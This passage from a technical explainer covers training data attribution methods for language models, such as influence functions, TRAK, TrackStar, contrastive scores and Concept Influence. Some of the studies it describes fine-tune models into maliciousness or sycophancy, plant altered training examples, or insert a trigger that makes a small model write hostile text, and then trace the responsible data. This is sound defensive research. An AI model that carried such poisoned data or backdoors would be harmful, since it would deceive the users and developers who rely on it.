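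After this step, the network is a logistic regression in which each example's gradient replaces its input. A single regression can handle any number of labels, because 1 − p is the total probability of all the incorrect ones. An alternative that Park and colleagues considered would need a separate yes-or-no problem for each pair of labels, which is a million problems for 1,000 kinds of image and 2.5 billion for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

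Park and colleagues chose log-odds partly because earlier work had found, in theory and in experiments, that a linear function of which training examples are included predicts log-odds well. TRAK's scores are meant to be added up, so they can predict a target accurately only if it responds to the training data in a roughly linear way. Park and colleagues advise against linearising the loss because it is a strongly curved function of the log-odds.

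The curve matters most when a researcher wants to predict the effect of removing many documents. Suppose ten documents each contribute 0.5 to the log-odds of a token with a probability of 0.99. Removing them would lower the log-odds from 4.60 to −0.40 and the probability to 0.40, so the loss would rise by 0.906. A linear approximation at the starting point, where the loss changes by only 0.01 per unit of log-odds, predicts a rise of 0.05. Adding up the effects on the log-odds and converting the result to a probability gives the right answer here, because the example assumes that these effects are additive.

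For a single token, using log-odds can make the predicted size of an effect more accurate without changing the ranking. It is less clear how far this advantage extends to generated text, because Park and colleagues measured the accuracy of their predictions mainly on image classifiers and on a language model that chose between two labels.

### The correction factor Q

TRAK also uses log-odds gradients for the training examples, but these need a correction because training changes the parameters in proportion to the gradient of each example's loss. TRAK therefore multiplies each example's log-odds gradient by a factor Q, the negative of the derivative of the loss with respect to the log-odds.

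$$Q = -\frac{\partial}{\partial m}\log\left(1 + e^{-m}\right) = 1 - p$$

An image whose correct label has a probability of 0.99 gets a factor of 0.01, because training on it again would barely change the model. For an example with one label, multiplying by Q gives exactly the loss gradient, apart from its sign, by the identity.

A training document for a language model has a label at every position. In an experiment on a model that fills gaps in text, Park and colleagues therefore summed the log-odds over the missing tokens. In *DSDM*, Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024) extended the sum to next-token prediction in order to select pretraining data. Their sum starts at the second token, the first one the model predicts.

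$$m(x) = \sum_{j=2}^{T} \log\frac{p(x_j \mid x_{<j})}{1 - p(x_j \mid x_{<j})}$$

They call this the "mean multi-class margin", although the formula is a sum. This makes no practical difference for their training examples because all of them have 1,024 tokens, and dividing by the length would rescale every margin equally.

The correction is a bigger problem because the identity requires a separate factor for each token. Engstrom and colleagues used one factor for the whole document, Q = 1 − p̄, where p̄ is the average probability of its tokens.

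$$\underbrace{\sum_t (1-p_t)\,\nabla m_t}_{\text{correction per token}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \underbrace{(1-\bar p)\sum_t \nabla m_t}_{\text{correction per document}}$$

These are equal if all the tokens have the same probability, which rarely happens in real text. Suppose a document has 90 tokens with probability 0.99 and 10 with probability 0.2, so the mean probability p̄ is 0.911. The total weight is 8.9 either way, but it is distributed across the tokens in almost the opposite way.

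| Tokens | Total weight, correction per token | Total weight, correction per document |
|---|---|---|
| 90 tokens at 0.99 | 0.9 | 8.0 |
| 10 tokens at 0.2 | 8.0 | 0.9 |

Applying the correction to each token separately puts 90 per cent of the weight on the ten tokens from which the model could still learn, whereas applying one factor to the whole document puts 90 per cent on tokens the model already predicted almost perfectly.

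Despite the shortcut, the scores were still useful for selecting data. Engstrom and colleagues averaged them over many target questions and used the averages to choose training data for models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. These models performed as well as models trained with twice the compute on randomly chosen data. Picking out a few documents for one answer is a harder test, because errors in the scores are not averaged out over many targets.

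### What happened in a model with 8 billion parameters

Chang and colleagues ran such a test while developing TrackStar. For each of 5,415 facts, they searched 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia abstracts for those with the highest scores. They measured success by the mean reciprocal rank, which is one divided by the rank of the first sentence that states the fact, averaged over all the facts. It would be 1 if such a sentence always ranked first and 0.1 if it always ranked tenth.

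Chang and colleagues obtained a mean reciprocal rank of 0.122 with the correction per token, but only 0.001 with one factor per document. The share of facts with a supporting sentence in the top ten fell from 19.4 to 0.1 per cent.

The factor 1 − p̄ ranged only from 0.6 to 1.0 across the candidate sentences, and Chang and colleagues found that it had little effect on the results. The missing weights on individual tokens made the results worse. Chang and colleagues also attribute TRAK's poor performance in their test partly to the lack of unit normalisation, which divides each gradient by its length. When they searched only 300 distractors per fact, as earlier studies had done, their version of TRAK scored 0.401, so a small test can hide the problem.

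A score meant to approximate the effect of ordinary training therefore needs the correction at each token. But Yu and colleagues found that log-odds gradients on training documents improved retrieval in fine-tuned models, so they are not always harmful.

Chang and colleagues then compared all three functions with the correction applied per token. They used unit normalisation and the same kind of curvature correction for each. They also ran a tail-patch test, in which they trained the model for one more step on a retrieved sentence and measured the change in the answer's probability.

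| Function | Mean reciprocal rank | Share of facts with a supporting sentence in the top ten | Average change in the answer's probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss (negative log-likelihood) | 0.295 | 40.6% | +0.87 |
| Log-odds | 0.293 | 40.3% | +0.87 |
| Logit | 0.288 | 38.8% | +0.71 |

Chang and colleagues conclude that the choice has fairly little effect, and they use the loss in TrackStar. For log-odds, this result follows from the identity, because they applied the factor to the gradients of both the training sentences and the answers, which turns each log-odds gradient back into a loss gradient. The first two rows should therefore be the same calculation, and the gap of 0.002 between them probably comes from numerical details.

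The logit row is a real comparison because the logit's gradient lacks the terms for competing tokens, and multiplying it by 1 − p does not restore them. Leaving them out barely affected the search for sentences that state the fact, but it reduced the average change in probability by almost a fifth. This fits the earlier example, in which a document raised the right answer's logit but raised a competitor's by more. The difference was measured on one model and one kind of question, so its size may not be the same in other settings.

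The experiment does not show whether uncorrected log-odds would be a better or worse target than the log-likelihood for a generated text. Testing this would require keeping the loss gradients for the training documents and changing only the target, from the log-likelihood to the plain sum of the tokens' log-odds. The facts in this test also had short answers, such as the name of a country or a profession, for which the two targets often agree or nearly agree. They can differ much more on a paragraph, where the model is almost certain of many words and unsure of a few.

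## Explaining a difference instead of a single likelihood

A training document's score reflects its effect on everything that makes the text probable, whether the researcher explains the log-likelihood or the log-odds. "George Washington." becomes more probable as a model learns English spelling, the habit of answering with a name and a full stop, and the names of American politicians. A document can score highly by contributing to any of these, so the highest-scoring documents may have nothing to do with why the model named Washington rather than someone else.

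In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on a mixture of neutral and extremist opinions, then asked it how to take revenge on someone. The model recommended violence, in a reply that also mentioned identity verification, privacy and free speech laws. The researchers wanted to know where the malice came from, so they grouped the training data by theme and looked for the groups that most influenced the likelihood of this reply. But the top groups included legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences.

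A researcher can isolate one feature of a text by subtracting the score for a similar text without the feature, subtracting the score computed with an earlier model, or replacing the likelihood with a measure of the feature.

### Subtracting the score of a similar text

The influence contrast is a document's influence score for the text of interest, y⁺, minus its score for a minimally different text, y⁻.

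$$\Delta I(d) = I(d, y^{+}) - I(d, y^{-})$$

The influence function is linear in the gradient of the target quantity, so this difference equals the document's score for a single target. That target is the logarithm of the ratio of y⁺'s probability to y⁻'s.

$$f_{\text{contrast}}(\theta) = \log p(y^{+} \mid x;\theta) - \log p(y^{-} \mid x;\theta) = \log\frac{p(y^{+} \mid x;\theta)}{p(y^{-} \mid x;\theta)}$$

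Some invented scores show how the ranking can change.

| Training document | Score for "George Washington." | Score for "Thomas Jefferson." | Influence contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz about films, with short answers | 0.040 | 0.039 | 0.001 |
| Alphabetical list of American presidents | 0.030 | 0.028 | 0.002 |
| Account of Washington's inauguration in 1789 | 0.020 | −0.010 | 0.030 |

The film quiz ranks first for the likelihood because the model learns the format of the answer from it. But it raises the log-likelihood of both names almost equally, so its effect on the difference between them is close to zero, and the account of the inauguration ranks first for that difference.

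In the difference between the log-likelihoods of "The boy hurt himself." and "The boy hurt herself.", the log-probabilities of the first three words cancel exactly because those words have the same context in both sentences. If "himself" and "herself" are one token each, the sum over the vocabulary also cancels for that pair, leaving the difference between their logits.

$$\log p(\text{himself} \mid c) - \log p(\text{herself} \mid c) = z_{\text{himself}} - z_{\text{herself}}$$

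Here c is the shared context. Unlike a single logit, this difference stays the same when a document raises every logit by the same amount. The tokens after the change have different contexts, so their terms cancel only approximately. A change in the first line of a long reply therefore gives a less clean comparison than one in the last line.

Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, applied this idea to errors in generated summaries, contrasting the wrong summary with a correct one. They explain that a classifier with few labels hardly needs the contrast, because anything that makes the right label more probable makes the others less probable. But a language model can make a correct summary more probable in many ways without changing the probability of the wrong one.

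In their main test, they changed "London" to "Belfast" in 1,234 training summaries of news articles, 0.6 per cent of the data, and trained a summarisation model until it made the same mistake. They then took five of the model's faulty summaries, changed "Belfast" back to "London" in each, and used the pairs to look for the altered training examples. The area under the precision-recall curve was 86.5 per cent with the contrast and 17.7 per cent without it. BM25, which only compares words, scored 2.7 per cent, and TracIn, an influence method that adds up gradient products over saved checkpoints, scored 2.1 per cent.

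The approach also worked on naturally occurring errors. Ladhak and colleagues corrected by hand 20 summaries that named people who did not appear in the original *New York Times* articles. After they removed the 50,000 highest-scoring training examples and retrained the model, the share of summaries with such names fell from 18.1 to 5.2 per cent, though the new summaries overlapped slightly less with the reference summaries. Removing the same number of examples chosen by TracIn lowered the share only to 17.9 per cent. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the contrast, since their full method also estimates influence differently and trains a classifier on the highest- and lowest-scoring examples.

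### A test with data that carries a known feature

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested the contrast on pretraining, where finding the true source of a behaviour is much harder. They removed from a training corpus every sentence they could find that contained a certain grammatical feature or fact, then trained one model on the full corpus and another on what remained. If only the model trained on the full corpus preferred the correct sentence to an incorrect one, they took the removed sentences to be the source of that preference and checked whether influence scores could find them.

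The models followed the design of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and had about 125 or 356 million parameters. The researchers trained them on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text, and another model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia for the facts. They compared three scoring methods. GradSim measures the similarity of two gradients without correcting for curvature, while TrackStar and K-FAC approximate the curvature matrix in different ways. All three used unit normalisation and searched about 5 million sentences for each feature.

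The four grammatical features were:

- quantifiers after "there", as in "There are few cars" against "There are all cars"
- reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself" against "The boy hurt herself"
- word order in questions, as in "Which girls ran?" against "Which ran girls?"
- negative polarity items, which are words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation or a question, as in "I'm not playing anymore" against "I'm playing anymore"

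The table gives the results for the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens. Accuracy is the share of sentence pairs in which the model gave the correct sentence the higher likelihood. The last three columns show the percentage of the ten highest-contrast sentences that had the feature.

| Feature | Accuracy, full data | Accuracy, feature removed | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
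| Quantifiers after "there" | 98.1 | 91.3 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0 | 54.0 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| Word order in questions | 58.7 | 44.5 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Reflexive pronouns | 75.0 | 49.9 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |

K-FAC was the best method for every grammatical feature. BM25 still found reflexives with 100 per cent precision, probably because Sindlinger and colleagues had defined the target sentences by a list of reflexive words, which a word search finds easily. BM25 matched the best influence method on word order in questions and did worse on everything else.

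For facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, precision was at most 35 per cent on the openly licensed corpus and 26 per cent on Wikipedia, with TrackStar slightly ahead. Among the ten highest-ranked Wikipedia sentences under K-FAC, 19 per cent mentioned both entities and 66 per cent mentioned just one. Fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22 per cent, overlapping with the other groups. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments' high ranking to unit normalisation, because it gives a single name more weight in a very short sentence.

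These figures for facts may be too pessimistic. The researchers removed sentences that mention both entities, and also sentences that mention only one if that entity appeared in fewer than 30,000 sentences. But when scoring the methods, they counted only sentences with both entities as hits. If the second model lost a fact because "Warsaw" no longer appeared often enough in its training data, a sentence that mentions only Warsaw would be a genuine source but would count as an error. The removal also lowered accuracy by only 3 to 4 percentage points, which left only 52 facts to test on the openly licensed corpus and 261 on Wikipedia.

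To test whether the contrast was necessary, Sindlinger and colleagues also ranked the sentences by their influence on the correct text alone. This worked nearly as well as the contrast for quantifiers after "there", word order in questions, and facts. For reflexives and negative polarity items, it found substantially fewer target sentences, and only the contrast separated them well from the rest of the corpus. Looking for sentences that made the wrong text less likely did worse than ranking by the correct text for both groups of phenomena, probably because the wrong text is only one of many possible mistakes.

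Nobody can tell in advance which group a new question will fall into, but computing both rankings instead of one adds little computation. Most of the work is computing the gradient of every training document, and a program can reuse those gradients for both texts. The second ranking needs only one more gradient, for the alternative text, and another round of dot products.

All these results come from small models and a single random seed. The grammatical tests also included only sentence pairs that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, which left as few as 33 pairs for negative polarity items.

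### Choosing the alternative text

Someone has to choose the alternative text, and the contrast explains every difference between the two texts, including unintended ones. Comparing "George Washington." with "Thomas Jefferson." favours documents that distinguish the first president from the third. Comparing it with "George W. Bush." favours documents that distinguish the first from the forty-third, and comparing it with "Washington, George." favours documents that put first names first.

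An implausible alternative can dominate the contrast. Suppose the original text has a probability of 0.9 and the alternative has a probability of 0.0001. A document that halves the alternative's probability gets a contrast of about 0.69, even if it barely changes the probability of the original text. No document could contribute more than 0.105 by making the original text more likely, since that text's probability cannot exceed 1. The highest-ranked documents would then mostly explain why the model is unlikely to produce a text that nobody expected from it. A plausible mistake is a better choice of alternative, and it helps to check whether a document's contrast comes from its score for the original text or for the alternative.

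Sindlinger and colleagues found several bad pairs in BLiMP, a benchmark of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One type pairs "Many skateboards also roll" with "Many skateboards ever roll". If a model's training data contains no negative polarity items, the word "ever" never appears in it, so the model rejects the second sentence because of the unfamiliar word and not through knowledge of grammar. On all of BLiMP's pairs for negative polarity items, a model trained on 130 million tokens scored 47.3 per cent when its training data included such items and 63.0 per cent when it did not. The researchers used pairs from another collection instead.

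Differences in length also affect the comparison, because summed log-likelihoods tend to favour the text with fewer tokens. The researchers' tokenizer splits "only", "himself" and the other reflexives into two tokens but keeps "even" as one. When they divided log-likelihoods by length to choose the test pairs, the number of usable pairs for reflexives fell from 354 to 222, while K-FAC's precision rose from 30.3 to 46.2 per cent. For negative polarity items, the number of pairs fell from 33 to 8 and precision fell from 50.9 to 27.5 per cent. The order of the three methods did not change, but the precision figures depend on which pairs the researchers include.

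Unit normalisation can also undo part of the cancellation. Suppose a document's gradient has length 1 and its dot product with the part shared by both texts' gradients is 0.4. If the two texts' gradients have lengths 2 and 4, dividing by those lengths reduces the shared contribution to 0.2 for one text and 0.1 for the other. Subtracting then leaves 0.1 instead of 0. Sindlinger and colleagues normalise each text's gradient before subtracting, so their contrast may contain some of this residue. Subtracting first and normalising the result once would avoid it.

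A single pair may also represent a general rule poorly. "The girl hurt herself" follows the same rule as "The boy hurt himself", but training on it may make "herself" more likely everywhere, so it may get a negative contrast for the sentence about the boy. In the largest models, 96 per cent of the reflexive sentences that K-FAC found contained the same reflexive as the test sentence, so the scores may have reflected word choice more than the agreement rule.

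Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reduce this dependence in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* by averaging over hundreds of pairs for each grammatical feature. The quantity they explain for each pair is the following loss, where δ is the log-likelihood of the correct sentence minus that of the incorrect one.

$$\ell = -\log\sigma(\delta) = -\log\frac{p(s^{+})}{p(s^{+}) + p(s^{-})}, \qquad \nabla\ell = -\sigma(-\delta)\,\nabla\delta$$

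The function σ(δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−δ)) turns the difference into a probability, so this is the loss of a model that chooses between two sentences. A pair that the model confidently gets right, with δ = 3, has a weight of 0.05, while a pair that it gets wrong, with δ = −1, has a weight of 0.73. The average therefore gives more weight to preferences that the model has not learned well.

Dai and colleagues trained five models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and studied 15 grammatical features. For each feature, they set aside the sentences that contained it and removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5 per cent of the corpus. After retraining, accuracy on new sentence pairs fell further than when they removed random sentences of similar length and vocabulary, for all 15 features and all five models. The median extra loss was about 12 percentage points.

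The effect was also specific to each feature. Removing a feature's own influential sentences lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, compared with only 0.3 when the removed sentences had been selected for another feature. If the rankings had mainly picked out sentences useful for English in general, accuracy should have fallen on every feature. The experiment did not include a ranking by the correct sentences alone, so it does not show how much the contrast contributed to this result.

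For generated text, explaining a difference works best when the question already compares two alternatives, such as two names, or an error and its correction. A paragraph has no natural alternative to compare it with. A researcher can change one claim at a time, but each change gives a separate explanation, and none of them covers the whole paragraph.

### Subtracting what the base model knew

When the training of interest is fine-tuning, one can also compare the text's log-likelihood before and after it. The obvious quantity to explain is the increase in log-likelihood from the base model's parameters θ₀ to the fine-tuned parameters θ′.

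$$f_{\text{gain}} = \log p(y \mid x;\theta') - \log p(y \mid x;\theta_0)$$

However, this does not change any score. The base model existed before fine-tuning, so reweighting a fine-tuning document cannot affect the second term. The gradient with respect to θ′ is the same with or without that term.

*Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) instead corrects the gradient of the training document. Its score has the following form, where f is the log-likelihood of the text.

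$$S(d) = \nabla f(\theta')^{\top}\left[\nabla \log p(d;\theta') - \beta\,\nabla \log p(d;\theta_0)\right]$$

They called this debiasing. The second gradient represents how the document would have affected the base model, and the researcher chooses β to set how much of that effect to remove. They left the curvature matrix out of the formula because they considered its effect on the scores minimal. In the complete method, they averaged the scores over checkpoints from several epochs, subtracted the score computed in the base model, and applied an influence contrast between correct and faulty outputs.

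They tested it on three chat models of 7 billion parameters, using the same kind of planted error as Ladhak and colleagues. For a Llama 2 model that had learned to write "China" instead of "England", an altered training example outranked an unaltered one 93.5 per cent of the time. This fell to 67.9 per cent without debiasing and to 84.8 per cent without averaging over checkpoints. With the complete method, 71.0 per cent of the 500 highest-ranked examples contained the planted error, compared with 15.8 per cent without debiasing.

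The original method of Ladhak and colleagues reached only 59.4 per cent on this data, barely better than chance, compared with 97.8 per cent in their own test of the same swap. The two tests used different models and different numbers of altered examples, so the cause of the gap is unclear. Still, the gap suggests that contrasting two texts may not be enough when the base model has already learned a great deal about both England and China.

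The reasoning behind the correction is weaker than the result. Once a model has fully learned a document, its gradient on that document is close to zero, while the base model's may have been large. If a document's score is 0.05 after fine-tuning and 0.50 in the base model, subtracting the base score with β = 1 gives −0.45, so a document from which the model learned exactly what the researcher is looking for could rank near the bottom. Averaging over early checkpoints, when the gradient is still large, should reduce this problem. Wu and colleagues measured the contribution of debiasing on only one model and one planted error, a name swap, which is much simpler than most things that fine-tuning changes.

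Debiasing also requires the base model, which developers do not always release. It helps little in tracing pretraining data, because the model before pretraining has random parameters. It also does not remove general effects of fine-tuning, such as learning to write short summaries.

Later two-model methods work differently. Bao and colleagues' two-stage formula does not subtract one model's score from the other's. Berdoz and colleagues compare a copy of the model adjusted towards the generated text with one adjusted away from it. Ladhak and colleagues' full method similarly adjusted one copy towards the faulty summaries and the other towards the corrected ones. Because both of Berdoz and colleagues' copies start from the same model and use the same text, the comparison does not remove prior knowledge or shared features such as format. TrackStar addresses shared features directly by down-weighting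 gradient directions common to all the texts in a task.

### Replacing the likelihood with a concept

Some features have no suitable alternative text. A malicious reply, for example, has thousands of harmless counterparts, and most differ from it in much more than malice. Kowal and colleagues therefore replace the likelihood with a measurement taken inside the model.

As a language model processes a text, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations. Earlier research found that certain directions in the space of activations correspond to traits such as malice or flattery. A direction can come from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, or from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. If v is the direction and a(x; θ) is the activations of one layer on a text x, the new target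 is their dot product, and the influence function takes its usual form with the curvature matrix H.

$$f_v(\theta) = v^{\top} a(x;\theta), \qquad I_v(d) = \nabla f_v(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \log p(d;\theta)$$

With this choice of sign, a positive score means the document strengthens the concept in the model's processing of x. The method, called Concept Influence, still needs a text x. For x, Kowal and colleagues used the fine-tuned model's replies that showed the trait most strongly, and averaged the gradients over several of them.

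They also derived versions that need less computation. If we ignore the curvature matrix and write J for the derivatives of the activations with respect to the parameters, the score becomes a product of three factors.

$$I_v(d) \approx v^{\top}\left(J_x J_d^{\top}\right)\nabla_a \log p(d;\theta)$$

Replacing the matrix in brackets with the identity matrix leaves the dot product of v with the gradient for the activations. This gradient points roughly from the activations of the model's own answer towards those of the training answer, so one can use the difference between the two instead. Leaving out the model's own answer gives the simplest version, which measures how strongly the training example activates the concept. The identity matrix is used only for speed, so the derivation does not guarantee that these faster scores will resemble the full one.

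| Method | What it computes for a training example | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Effect on the log-likelihood of a reply | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | Effect on the concept's activation | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection Difference | Concept in the training answer minus concept in the model's own answer | 142 seconds |
| Vector Filter | Concept in the training answer | 57 seconds |

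The times for the first two methods do not include the work of inverting the curvature matrix.

To test the rankings, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on four datasets: extremist opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty solutions to school math problems. Half the examples in each dataset were harmless. They ranked all the examples, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, trained again, and had another language model rate how malicious or sycophantic the new model was on a scale from 0 to 100.

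On all four datasets, removing the examples ranked highest by Concept Influence reduced malice in the Qwen model more than removing those chosen by the ordinary influence function. The versions that need less computation did well on opinions and medical advice, where the harmful examples resemble malicious replies. On the mathematics data, the Vector Filter sometimes failed completely. A wrong sum does not look malicious, even if training on many of them makes the model more malicious, and only a method that estimates the effect of training can be expected to detect that effect. For sycophancy in the same model, Projection Difference was the best method on opinions and medical advice.

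For the reply about revenge, Concept Influence ranked themes such as historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality highest. Kowal and colleagues note that its top theme scored almost 2,000 times as high as the top theme for the likelihood. That ratio means little, because one score measures a change in an activation and the other a change in a log-probability. Multiplying v by ten would multiply only the first score by ten.

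The advantage was less clear on OASST1, a collection of real conversations written by volunteers, about 2 to 3 per cent of them toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its malice rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5 per cent of the data that the Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same score of 67 and a malice rating of 0.8. Concept Influence did slightly worse than the ordinary influence function when the researchers kept very little data, and better once they kept more than 10 per cent. All these malice ratings lie within two points of each other on a 100-point scale.

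The results depend on the direction chosen. If a probe detects violent subjects rather than malicious intent, a history of slavery will score highly whether or not it makes the model malicious. Choosing a direction usually requires knowing what to look for, but Kowal and colleagues also tried a case without that knowledge. They trained a small story-writing model to produce hostile text after a trigger, then looked for features that appeared only after this training. When they ranked examples by their influence on these features, they could identify those containing the trigger with an area under the precision-recall curve of up to 95 per cent.

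Concept Influence also explains the strength of a concept in the model rather than the generated text. A document may strengthen a concept without making a particular reply more probable, because many replies express the same concept. The retraining experiments accordingly measured malice across many answers rather than the log-likelihood of one. This measure suits a developer who wants a less malicious model, but it leaves out most of what someone needs to know to trace a sentence to the training data.

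A later method, *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), uses the log-probability again. It fits a linear regression that predicts the log-probability of a refusal from the activations of 75 sparse autoencoder features, then estimates how training data changes that regression. If X contains the activations for a set of prompts and Y the log-probabilities of refusing them, the regression weights W are as follows.

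$$W = \left(X^{\top}X + \lambda I\right)^{-1} X^{\top} Y$$

The λ term keeps the weights from growing too large. A document can then matter because it changes how strongly a prompt activates a feature such as "request to humiliate someone", or how much that feature contributes to a refusal. This connects the concepts to a likelihood, but only to the extent that a linear formula with 75 features can predict it.

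## From the likelihood gradient to a score for each training document

The gradient of the target quantity f gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise f fastest. A training document influences the completion to the extent that training on it moves the parameters in that direction. The influence function estimates this effect under the simplifying assumption that the final parameters minimise the average loss over all N documents.

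### Deriving the influence function

The loss on a document d is its negative log-likelihood. If d gets a small extra weight ε, training ends at slightly different parameters, θ(ε).

$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \left[-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(z_i;\theta) \;-\; \epsilon \log p(d;\theta)\right]$$

The gradient of the expression in brackets is zero at a minimum. Differentiating that condition with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives the rate at which the parameters change as the weight grows. H, the curvature matrix in its original form, is the Hessian of the average loss.

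$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} - \nabla \log p(d;\theta) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = H^{-1}\,\nabla \log p(d;\theta)$$

The chain rule turns this movement into a change in f, the log-likelihood of the completion y given the prompt x.

$$I(d) = \frac{df}{d\epsilon} = \nabla \log p(y \mid x;\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \log p(d;\theta)$$

The influence score is the inner product of the log-likelihood gradients of the completion and the training document d, weighted by the inverse curvature matrix. A positive score means that giving d more weight makes the completion more likely.

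Grosse and colleagues put a minus sign in front of the formula above because they use the gradient of the document's loss instead of its log-likelihood. TrackStar needs no minus sign because it uses loss gradients for both texts, and the two sign changes cancel.

Adding one more copy of d corresponds to ε = 1/N and changes f by about I(d)/N.

To see what the curvature matrix does, suppose a model has two parameters. The gradient of the completion's log-likelihood is (1, 1), and the curvature is 10 for the first parameter and 1 for the second.

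| Document | Gradient | Plain inner product | Score with inverse curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0.2) | 2 + 0.2 = 2.2 | 2/10 + 0.2/1 = 0.40 |
| B | (0.5, 0.6) | 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 | 0.5/10 + 0.6/1 = 0.65 |

Document A scores higher on the plain product, but document B scores higher once curvature is included. A's gradient lies mostly along the first parameter, where even a small move sharply raises the loss on the rest of the training data, so training on the other documents would undo most of A's effect. Few other documents depend on the second parameter, so more of B's effect survives.

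### What the formula estimates in a large model

The derivation assumes that training ended at a unique minimum. Large language models have so many parameters that many different settings can fit the data equally well, and then H may have no inverse. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, because more training would be expensive and could cause overfitting. Some curvatures can be negative away from a minimum. If the second curvature in the example were −1, document B's score would be 0.05 − 0.6 = −0.55, and a helpful document would look harmful. Grosse and colleagues report that earlier work traced most of the error of influence functions in neural networks to the lack of a unique minimum and to stopping before reaching one.

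With a modified curvature matrix, the formula approximates the proximal Bregman response function, which is well defined even if training has not converged. This function maps a weight ε on d to the parameters obtained by adjusting the final parameters θˢ to make d more likely, while penalising changes in the model's predictions on the training data and movement away from θˢ.

$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta, \theta^s) \;-\; \epsilon \log p(d;\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2\right]$$

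The first term is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the outputs have moved. For a language model with a softmax and the cross-entropy loss, it equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new next-token probabilities, summed over the positions in document i. It has the following form, where c is the text before a position and v runs over the vocabulary.

$$D_i(\theta,\theta^s) = \sum_{c}\sum_v p(v \mid c;\theta^s)\,\log\frac{p(v \mid c;\theta^s)}{p(v \mid c;\theta)}$$

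Both penalties are zero at θˢ, so θˢ is the minimum when ε is zero, wherever training stopped. Repeating the earlier differentiation gives a score with a different matrix in the middle.

$$I(d) = \nabla f(\theta^s)^{\top}\,(G + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla \log p(d;\theta^s)$$

G is the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which measures how much a small change in the parameters changes the model's predictions. It has no negative curvature, so adding the damping term λ makes it invertible.

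Damping can also change the ranking. In the example, λ = 1 gives document A a score of 0.28 and document B a score of 0.35. With λ = 10, the scores are 0.12 and 0.08, so A ranks first again. A very large λ makes all the curvatures nearly equal, so the ranking approaches that of the plain inner product.

The score now describes a small adjustment to the finished model and does not directly describe the training run that produced it. Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss changes that reorganise a model during training, such as the formation of complex circuits. They tested their scores against the proximal Bregman response function, but did not test how well that function reflects training.

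### Approximating the curvature with EK-FAC

For a model with 52 billion parameters, G would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Earlier work avoided storing the matrix by using an iterative method called LiSSA, which repeatedly multiplies a gradient by small samples of the curvature. This can take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient.

Grosse and colleagues replaced the iteration with an approximation called EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. It first ignores interactions between layers, so each layer gets its own, much smaller matrix. Within a layer, the gradient at one token is the product of two vectors, the activations a entering the layer and the gradient s at its output. The older K-FAC method assumes that a and s vary independently.

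$$G_{\text{layer}} \approx \mathbb{E}[a a^{\top}] \otimes \mathbb{E}[s s^{\top}] = A \otimes S$$

The symbol ⊗ denotes the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of A by the whole matrix S. The inverse of A ⊗ S is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, so a program only has to invert A and S. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has 67 million weights. Its exact curvature matrix would have 4.5 quadrillion entries, while A and S together have 285 million.

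The eigenvectors of A and S define directions in which the approximate curvature is diagonal, as it was in the two-parameter example. K-FAC calculates the curvature in each direction by multiplying an eigenvalue of A by an eigenvalue of S. EK-FAC uses the same directions but measures the curvature in each one as the average squared gradient along it. With the directions as the columns of Q and the measured curvatures in Λ, correcting a gradient g takes three steps.

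$$(G+\lambda I)^{-1} g \approx Q\,(\Lambda + \lambda I)^{-1}\,Q^{\top} g$$

Working from right to left, the program expresses g in these directions, divides each component by its curvature plus λ, and converts the result back. To estimate Λ, it samples next tokens from the model's predictions instead of using the actual ones, because only the sampled version matches G.

The method needs a lot of memory. For the layer above, the eigenvectors and measured curvatures take up 5.25 times as much space as the weights. Grosse and colleagues saved memory by computing influence only through the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which hold most of the parameters and which earlier research had linked to factual knowledge. They treated the attention layers and embeddings as fixed, so they may have missed influence through them.

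Since the approximation treats layers separately, a document's score is the sum of one score per layer. On average, influence was spread roughly evenly across the layers. Scores from the lowest and highest layers tended to be higher for passages that shared wording with the completion, while scores from the middle layers tended to be higher for passages with more abstract similarities to it. Using only a few layers to save time therefore also affects what kind of passage ranks highest.

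### Searching the training data

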